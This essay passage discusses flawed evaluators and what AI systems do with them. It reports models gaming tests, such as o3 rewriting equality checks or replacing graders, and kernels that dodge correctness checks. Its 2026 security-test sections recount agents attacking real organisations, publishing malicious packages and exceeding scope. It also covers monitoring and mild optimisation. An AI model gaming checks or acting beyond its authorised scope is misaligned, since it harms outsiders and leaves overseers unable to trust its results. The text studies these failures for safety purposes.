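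Users who knew the subject got much better results. On one problem, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record until Georgiev and colleagues gave it the code for a known construction.

### Impossibly high scores

The clearest exploit came from the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted. It asks for a function that overlaps as much as possible with a shifted copy of itself, whatever the shift between 0 and 1. For a function *f* that is never negative, the score is

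$$\text{score}(f)=\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2}$$

Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. Sooner or later it always proposed a highly irregular one that exploited the estimation method and got an impossibly high score.

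Suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve from its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. If a curve has a very thin spike at each of those points, the evaluator will give it the area of a solid block, although its true area is almost zero. No ordinary curve looks like this, so the evaluator would pass any test its author was likely to think of.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are flat except for jumps at fixed intervals. If the steps have width *h* and heights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the overlap at a shift of *k* steps is exactly

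$$\int f(x)\,f(x+kh)\,dx = h\sum_i a_i\,a_{i+k}$$

The overlap changes linearly between one whole number of steps and the next, so its minimum must occur at a whole number of steps (provided that a shift of 1 is also a whole number of steps), and the evaluator can find it exactly. This repair doesn't change the objective, and it removes the candidates that the evaluator can't measure. It loses little, because a step function with enough steps can come close to almost any useful shape. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve used 50,000 steps to raise the record from about 0.902 to 0.961.

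Similar weaknesses appeared elsewhere. An evaluator may check that a function is never negative by testing it at many points, but a function that dips below zero between those points will pass. A search can also exploit rounding errors, so for some problems Georgiev and colleagues wrote a slower evaluator that calculates with exact fractions. For the kissing number, they accepted overlaps of less than about 10⁻²⁰ between balls, because a mathematical argument could turn an arrangement with such small overlaps into an exact one.

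They were also lucky that a theorem limited the true score to 0.411, so anything higher had to be false. Without that theorem, an inflated score of 0.45 could have passed for a discovery until somebody recalculated it more carefully.

Preparing a problem took them a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints needed to guide it towards valid solutions. The difference is plausible because a published mathematical problem comes with an exact statement. In other subjects, people often discover what they should have asked for only after seeing a bad answer, as Dantzig did with the bouillon cubes.

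### Sakana's fast kernels

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined a language model with evolutionary search to write faster CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips and do most of the arithmetic in training AI models. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks.

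Outsiders soon tested the kernels. One found that Sakana's code made training three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle bug. Sakana then admitted that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 401* (2025) that the system had "essentially marked its own homework".

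Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a Stanford benchmark for such kernels, describes how this kind of exploit can work. The evaluator calculates the right answer, runs the new kernel and compares the two results. If the new kernel does nothing, its output may occupy memory that still holds the right answer, so the two results match.

The objective made this fault particularly damaging:

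$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{time taken by the original code}}{\text{time taken by the new kernel}}$$

A correct kernel has to do the arithmetic, which limits its speed. A kernel that does nothing takes almost no time, so if it passes the correctness check, it scores higher than every correct kernel. The search will return such a kernel even if it is only one of 10,000 candidates.

The limit on how fast a genuine kernel can run can also expose false results. If a chip can read at most 2 terabytes of memory a second, no kernel can read 20 gigabytes in less than a hundredth of a second, so a faster time must be a mistake. The theorem in the overlap problem provides the same kind of check. Such limits catch only absurd results, however, and a false speed-up of 20 per cent would look reasonable.

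In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana apologised and said it had made the evaluation code more robust and was revising its paper. It also said the system could find new exploits in the benchmark's tasks beyond the original fault.

### Coding agents that pass tests without solving the task

In an evolutionary search, a faulty program can spread without the language model detecting the error in the evaluator. A coding agent, by contrast, can read the test, find the weakness and write code to exploit it in a single attempt.

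METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) measured this in OpenAI's o3. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, gave the model two sets of tasks in software development and AI research. It found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on the first set, HCAST, and in about 30 per cent on the second, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward-hacked in every run.

In one run, o3 was supposed to write a fast kernel, but its code interfered with the timing and looked up the answer that the evaluator had already calculated. In another, it changed what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded. A third solution replaced the evaluator with one that always awarded full marks.

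METR suggests that RE-Bench had the higher rate partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have led o3 to think of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder. Both rates may be too low, since METR's methods for finding suspicious runs were unreliable. When METR tried two of them on an older model's runs, they found five cases together, but each missed at least one that the other caught.

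METR added different instructions to one RE-Bench task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the instructions said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in 14 of the 20 runs. METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that o3 may not have believed it. Human testers had a financial reason to score highly on the same tasks, but METR knows of only one who did anything similar.

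A misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably said yes. METR also notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, and concludes that it had learned the habit in training, where similar shortcuts had earned rewards. If so, a faulty evaluator in training can lead a model to look for faults in other evaluators long afterwards, and describing the new task more clearly would not be enough to prevent this.

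*ImpossibleBench* (2025) changed coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass the tests. For instance, the instructions might ask for a program that adds two numbers, while a test requires 2 plus 2 to equal 5. Every pass is therefore an exploit, so no one has to decide which runs count as cheating. Leading models passed often, and stronger models generally did so more than weaker ones. The benchmark cleanly measures whether a model will exploit a test that contradicts its instructions, but not how often it does so in ordinary work, where most tasks have honest solutions.

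A more recent study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, is much closer to Sakana's work. It had agents improve GPU kernels and other algorithms over many rounds, and compared the score the agents could see with their performance on a hidden set of realistic tasks. It analysed thousands of runs by three leading models in five configurations. Like the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the hidden tasks reveal when the visible score goes up but the real performance doesn't.

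METR considers the exploits it saw fairly harmless, since o3 usually described openly what it was doing and the resulting code failed in obvious ways. METR wrote this before agents in security tests reached real systems in 2026. It also warns against simply punishing a model whenever a monitor catches an exploit, because this still rewards exploits that the monitor misses. It prefers to use the monitor to find faults in the scoring program and then repair them. This is sensible but slow, because somebody must first notice each fault.

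### Why proof checkers are more reliable

Mathematics has a much better evaluator in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check each step. Lean rejects a proof that contains a single invalid step, however plausible or well written it is. An author can mark a step as unproven with the word "sorry", but anyone can search for these markers.

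Suppose a search tries candidates until one passes. If *p* is the share of candidates that are right, and *ε* the chance that the evaluator passes a wrong one, the chance that the accepted answer is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{(1-p)\,\varepsilon}{p+(1-p)\,\varepsilon}$$

assuming that the evaluator never rejects a right answer.

| Share of candidates that are right | Evaluator passes 1 in 100 wrong answers | Passes 1 in 10,000 | Passes none |
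|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% wrong | 1% wrong | 0% wrong |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% wrong | 50% wrong | 0% wrong |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% wrong | 99% wrong | 0% wrong |

An evaluator that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be nearly useless for hard ones, where right answers are rare. The table also makes faulty evaluators look better than they are, because it treats each candidate as an independent draw. AlphaEvolve builds new candidates from high-scoring ones, so after it finds one exploit it will produce many more.

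A proof checker belongs in the last column, or very close to it. Any software may have bugs, but the part of Lean that checks proofs is small, and people can run the same proof through a separately written checker. The strength of the search therefore hardly matters, and a proof that Lean accepts is no less reliable if it was the only success in a billion attempts.

Georgiev and colleagues used Lean to check one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries, a new construction for a three-dimensional version of the Kakeya problem. A second system, Deep Think, proved that the construction worked and gave a formula for its size, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. The same process failed in four dimensions because the proof needed harder mathematics, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

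### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

By 2026 companies were using AI to write large numbers of proofs. In August OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The results came with Lean proofs that contained no "sorry" markers, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results into 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

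Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts a day after their release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims.

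By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He was most concerned about the manuscripts without Lean proofs.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. These failures don't affect whether a result with a Lean proof is true, but they matter a great deal for judging results without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solved 300 of 4,000 problems, and a reviewer accepted all of those solutions but also 2 per cent of the 3,700 failures. The reviewer would accept 374 papers, 74 of them wrong. Readers who saw only the accepted papers could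 not tell how many mistakes to expect.

Checking by hand is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant and found one that Lean had verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Outsiders can't check the proof of another claim at all. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that a committee of five physicists is withholding it until they are convinced it is correct.

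### What people still have to check

Lean shows that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, and the statement can be wrong. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Suppose someone writes this in Lean but forgets the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so a search could immediately disprove the statement with

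$$0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$$

Lean would correctly accept this disproof, but the disproof has no bearing on Fermat's theorem. The missing word is the same kind of fault as Dantzig's missing limit on salt. A statement can also be too weak, or it can assume conditions that nothing satisfies. If the conditions can't be satisfied, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. A strong search makes these mistakes more likely to matter, because the faulty version is often much easier to prove than the intended one.

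The Lean proof may also fail to match the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Its model spent about 88 hours on the solution and another 17 formalising and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two versions in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). They report that the Lean code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the written proof does, and give one of its lemmas as an example.

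The difference probably doesn't affect the main result. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not quite the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But the Lean version can't verify the written argument, which is the one mathematicians would read to learn why the result is true. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

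Even so, people who trust a proof checker can skip a thousand-page proof and read only the statement and the definitions it uses. They can also test these, for instance by confirming that known examples fit the definitions and that the statement doesn't have a trivial solution. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, and an expert can check it in a minute. The Navier–Stokes statement takes more care, because it depends on exact definitions of a fluid's motion and of what counts as well behaved. Mathematicians agree on those definitions, but there is no agreed formal statement of what it means for a machine to act safely in the physical world.

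## Security tests with wrong settings in 2026

AI companies use capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well their models can hack. The tester hides a piece of text, called the flag, in a made-up company's network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Scoring is almost as reliable as proof checking, since a program only has to compare two pieces of text. But the comparison doesn't show which machines the model broke into on the way. The exercise is therefore safe only if every machine the model can reach is a mock-up, and in several tests in 2026 some of those machines were real.

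The first case to become public was of a different kind. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a sealed security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents.

### Three breaches at Anthropic

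Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic's prompts told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a wrong setting had given the models access, and neither company knew. The models had received their usual safety training but ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because Anthropic wanted to measure their full ability.

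Claude Opus 4.7's target was a made-up company with the same name as a real company's website. When it had trouble reaching the made-up company, it attacked the real one in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry most Python programmers use to install software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. The model then got into one firm's live database.

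The third model, an internal research version, lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems. Much later, it identified the company as real and stopped.

Anthropic found the three incidents about three months after the earliest, which happened in April. The two organisations it could contact had not detected the activity. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found that one in August, then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

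### A false statement where a rule was needed

The objective in these exercises was correct, because Anthropic did want the models to find the flag. The description of the environment was wrong, and this exposed a missing constraint, since none of the prompts listed which systems the model could attack. A sealed network makes such a list unnecessary because the model can't reach outside machines, but the wrong setting made them reachable.

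The statement about the internet also made real machines look simulated. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to everything it can reach being simulated, then encounters several independent signs of a real network, each 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability that the network is real rises to 2 per cent after one sign, 29 per cent after two and 89 per cent after three. A false prompt can therefore excuse a mistake early in a run, but the excuse weakens as signs accumulate, and these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The excuse is stronger if the signs aren't independent. A perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them, and the research model concluded that it was in one.

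Some of the exercises had also become impossible to complete as intended. When no permitted action can reach the flag, a model can succeed only by breaking the rules, as in ImpossibleBench's coding tasks. The research model had lost its target, and the early Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after being unable to abort its task. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of the target disappearing.

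### The same testing firm at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular also tested models for other companies. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular exercise. As before, the prompt ruled out internet access, the setting was wrong, and the made-up target shared its name with a real domain. The model found credentials and used them to operate the site.

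Meta confirmed a similar breach the next day. In a statement that the blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes from CNN, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, made changes to another company's internal systems. OODA Loop's *Meta AI Model Hacked Outside Company, Adding to Concerns Over Rogue Bots* reports that the same benchmark test was behind some of the earlier incidents.

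Several companies' models therefore did similar things after similar mistakes by one supplier, so a peculiarity of Claude's training is unlikely to explain all the breaches. Because the mistakes share a supplier, the cases are not independent evidence about how often testers get their settings wrong. Irregular said in a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that the episode was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open.

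### A test with the internet on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

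This went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI's security team spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

Faulty inputs still contributed to the behaviour. According to OpenAI's account, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain what the agents could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

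The models also behaved differently from each other. Of the 10 runs, nine were among Mythos 5's 43 (21 per cent) and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3 per cent). The other five models took no such actions. If the faulty prompts were spread evenly across the models, the settings alone can't explain that difference.

### Wrong settings or unsafe models

In July Anthropic described its breaches as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in how the models behave. On this reading, testers misinformed the models and left a network open, so they should correct the prompt and close the network. Willison takes a similar view of the AISI incident and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters.

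Critics of this reading can reply that people will always get some settings wrong, so a system that notices signs of a real target and carries on is unsafe under any configuration. Opus 4.7 is the clearest example. In all four of its runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

By September Anthropic had moved some way towards this second view. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. It now found that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

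Part of the evidence came from showing Mythos 5's observations to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 per cent of the observations to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence that way in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the run after editing what the model had just seen. When Anthropic added stronger signs of a real network at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays, much the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and in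 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

These results are hard to reconcile with the explanation that a false prompt misled a careful model. If the false belief had been the main cause, weakening it should have reduced the attacks. However, the replays began partway through a run, after the model had already started exploring outside its environment, and edited records can't reproduce the original conditions exactly.

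The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it first appeared. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, about half of such runs would stop within 120 actions. If the chances are closely linked, a run that doesn't stop early might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is the case.

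In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so the result doesn't show what they would do to a target they believed was real.

### AISI's September simulation

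AISI built a simulation to study this behaviour without risk to outsiders and published the results on 28 September. It tested three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra before its public release. One behaviour it measured was the supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

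AISI ran the tests under unusual conditions, with the filters designed to block such attacks switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the simulation had no internet connection and that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to try something else. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

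That reply is a kind of configuration fault, because a person would presumably have refused. But AISI also rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. The attacks were occasional, which suggests that clearer wording helps, but it should have stopped them entirely if wrong inputs were the whole explanation.

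The gap between the models supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than it appears to. The figures count completed attacks, so they reflect skill as well as willingness, and a less capable model might try just as often and fail. However, AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often in general. The test's main limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour. The test is therefore good evidence that Astra sometimes ignores a stated boundary, but it doesn't show whether Astra would continue attacking a target it recognised as real.

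OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. At Astra's launch on 3 September, OpenAI claimed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out independent findings that OpenAI had included in its technical documentation. Both results could be right, since a model might respect limits on most tasks and still break them on a hard hacking task after repeated failures. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not observing failures does not prove reliability across settings.

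### What the testers changed

A breach happens only when a route is open and the model uses it. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 runs have an accidental route to the internet. A model that attacks in 80 per cent of those runs causes 80 breaches, and one that attacks in 30 per cent causes 30. If better checks leave only 10 runs with an open route, the totals fall to 8 and 3. Correcting the settings is therefore probably the quickest way to reduce the harm. But this calculation assumes that the model can't open a route itself, and that assumption becomes less safe as models become more capable.

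Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models while it made changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, lists what it now asks of testers:

- Keep the internet off by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Under close supervision, have the model try to escape from the test environment before the real runs begin.
- Confirm that each exercise has a solution.
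- State what is in and out of scope, and write the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of scope.

An instruction, unlike a claim, stays valid even when the setting is wrong, but the model may become less likely to follow it during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before the model's next turn, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule at the start of a 30-hour run might work differently, but testers can't assume that writing it once is enough.

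Monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests. Another kind of monitor, which analyses the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

The models' behaviour may itself come partly from faulty inputs during training, as METR suspected was true of o3's habit of exploiting tests. While overhauling its training tasks in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as being broken or having exploitable scoring. It later trained a model on 80 exploitable tasks as an experiment. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, and it misbehaved more than any other model Anthropic tested. Anthropic suspects that leftover faults of this kind contributed to the breaches,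 but it has not found a definite cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

AISI also tightened its control of internet access and began checking that tasks can be solved as intended, but a test it reported in December still had a wrong setting. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated network called Zero Energy in every completed run. A configuration error had given them more access at the start than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show whether they could have got that far from outside. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI had kept the internet off throughout. This time the mistake affected only the measurement.

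## Limiting how hard the system searches

People will probably keep making mistakes in the inputs, as the security testers did in 2026. One way to reduce the damage from these mistakes is to limit the search. The case for this starts from the argument in which Stuart Armstrong introduced siren worlds in 2014.

### Siren worlds

Armstrong imagines an evil AI confined so well that it can only describe possible futures and give accurate instructions for reaching them. People inspect each future and decide whether to bring it about. The AI chooses which futures to describe, so it designs ones that pass inspection and hide as much misery as possible. It can hide a lot, because any inspection covers only a small part of a world.

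Armstrong then considers the same scenario without the AI. The futures it would have designed are still possible, so a search through every future for the one that does best on inspection could find them without any evil mind, much as the outcome pump found the explosion. He also expects such a search to find marketing worlds, where there is no deliberate hidden evil but everything is sacrificed to impressing the inspector. People in a happy world don't spend their days announcing that they are happy, so their world would do worse on inspection than one where everybody does. An automatic check before the inspection wouldn't solve this, because the search would then favour worlds that also pass the check.

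### Searching fewer worlds

Armstrong's remedy is to search less. He supposes, for illustration, that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is deceptive (a siren or marketing world). Deceptive worlds always rank highest, so searching every world will return one, even though acceptable worlds are 10²⁰ times as common. A smaller random sample can contain many acceptable worlds and no deceptive ones.

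| Worlds sampled | Expected number acceptable | Expected number deceptive | Top-ranked world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁹ | 0.1 | 10⁻²¹ | Probably mediocre |
| 10¹⁰² | 100 | 10⁻¹⁸ | Acceptable |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Acceptable |
| 10¹²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1 | Deceptive, with a 63% chance |
| 10¹²² | 10²² | 100 | Deceptive |

Armstrong suggested sampling 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds, but with these numbers a much larger sample would also be safe. Even with 10¹¹⁰ worlds, the chance of including a deceptive one is one in ten billion.

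A commenter objected that a smaller sample contains the same proportion of deceptive worlds. Armstrong replied that the proportion doesn't matter, because the search returns only the top-ranked world and a single deceptive one ranks above any number of acceptable ones. This is right, but the commenter's deeper objection was that relaxing the search for one quality doesn't improve the qualities that nobody specified. If the inspector's score is unrelated to those qualities among the worlds that pass, the top-ranked world will on average be no worse in those respects than one picked at random.

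Armstrong answers that there is a trade-off between looking good and being good. Suppose one powerful AI looks after independent, happy people, and another keeps puppets that it can make do or say anything. The second can score higher on any scale that both AIs know about. This answers the objection only where there is a trade-off like the one that drove diversity and well-being to zero on the recommendation website.

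The commenter also suspected that Armstrong was assuming the random worlds would be plausible ones. A sample of plausible futures, unlike a sample of all physically possible ones, already reflects human values, because people try to bring about futures they like. Another of Armstrong's suggestions explicitly relies on this. If people face 25 yes-or-no decisions about the future, these lead to about 33 million worlds, few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them, provided that none of the decisions switches on an AI that itself optimises for passing inspection. A computer could also search 33 million worlds, whereas none could examine 10¹⁰⁰.

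### Satisficers

Armstrong agreed with a suggestion that it would be better still for the system to take the first acceptable world it finds. With his numbers, only about one acceptable world in 10²⁰ is deceptive, so this rule is almost certainly safe however long the search lasts. A system that accepts any option above some standard is called a satisficer.

The rule is safe only because the worlds turn up at random. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an online encyclopaedia entry, explains what can go wrong otherwise, using the example of an AI whose job is to paint one car pink. Its score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 if none is. Once one car is pink, a second adds nothing to the score. But the AI can't be certain that it has succeeded, so a plan with a 99.99 per cent chance of success beats one with 99.9 per cent, and the AI may keep using resources to push the chance higher.

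A true satisficer would accept any plan with, say, a 95 per cent chance of success. A modest plan could qualify, but so would one that turns every reachable object into pink cars. A plan to build a second AI that maximises might also qualify, and the satisficer has no particular reason either to choose that plan or to avoid it. The threshold doesn't specify how the system should choose among the plans that meet it, and Arbital points out that taking the highest-ranked option is often as easy to program as taking a random good one.

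### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that does specify this. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution *γ*, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative odds the same:

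$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

(An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.) No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Let *c(a)* be any harm that the score leaves out, where *c* is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

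The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the system just drew from the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Suppose one ordinary action in a million causes a catastrophe, and *q* is 0.01. In the worst case, all the catastrophic actions are in the top 1 per cent, where they make up one action in 10,000. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore at most 10⁻⁴. A maximiser would certainly cause a catastrophe if a catastrophic action had the highest score.

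Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee can achieve a higher expected score. If a rule made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as *γ* does, all the harm might come from that one action, and the guarantee would fail. Each action therefore has a maximum probability of *γ(a)*/*q*. A quantilizer achieves the best expected score by giving the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability until the total reaches 1.

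*Explained simply quantilizers*, a LessWrong discussion, treats this theorem as the most important part of the work, because developers already use a KL penalty to keep language models close to a starting model. That penalty limits only an average, so in the analysis by Kwa and colleagues, a model could exploit rare but very large errors. A quantilizer instead limits each action separately.

The same discussion suggests best-of-*n* sampling as a simpler substitute. It makes no action more than *n* times as likely, so the best of 100 has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. The quantilizer does slightly better for the same risk, since its pick ranks on average above 99.5 per cent of ordinary actions, compared with 99.0 per cent for the best of 100.

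### When solutions are rare

The guarantee is most useful for easy tasks. Suppose people steering a robot with a joystick manage to make coffee half the time. A quantilizer that draws on their attempts with *q* = 0.25 will make coffee every time, and no accident will be more than four times as likely as when people steer.

Now suppose that only one action in a billion solves a problem. To solve it reliably, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about 10⁻⁹. If one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic, the limit on the chance of a catastrophe becomes

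$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-9}} = 1{,}000$$

No probability can exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. A catastrophe may still be unlikely, since the catastrophic actions may all have low scores, but the guarantee was meant for cases in which nobody knows whether they do.

Running a gentler quantilizer many times doesn't avoid the problem. With *q* = 10⁻⁴, each run has at most a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a solution. Finding one would take about 100,000 runs, and the upper bound on expected catastrophes over those runs is again 1,000. Repetition helps only if people can test each candidate safely before they use it.

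*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) has a similar result for an agent that moves between states, some of which are corrupt, meaning that they display a false reward. The agent picks at random from the states whose displayed reward is at or above a threshold. Suppose there are a million states, at most 1,000 of them corrupt, and about 31,600 reach a threshold of 0.968 out of 1. Even if all the corrupt states are in that group, they are only about 3 per cent of it, so the agent's average true reward is at least 0.94. But if only 1,000 states reached the threshold, all of them might be corrupt.

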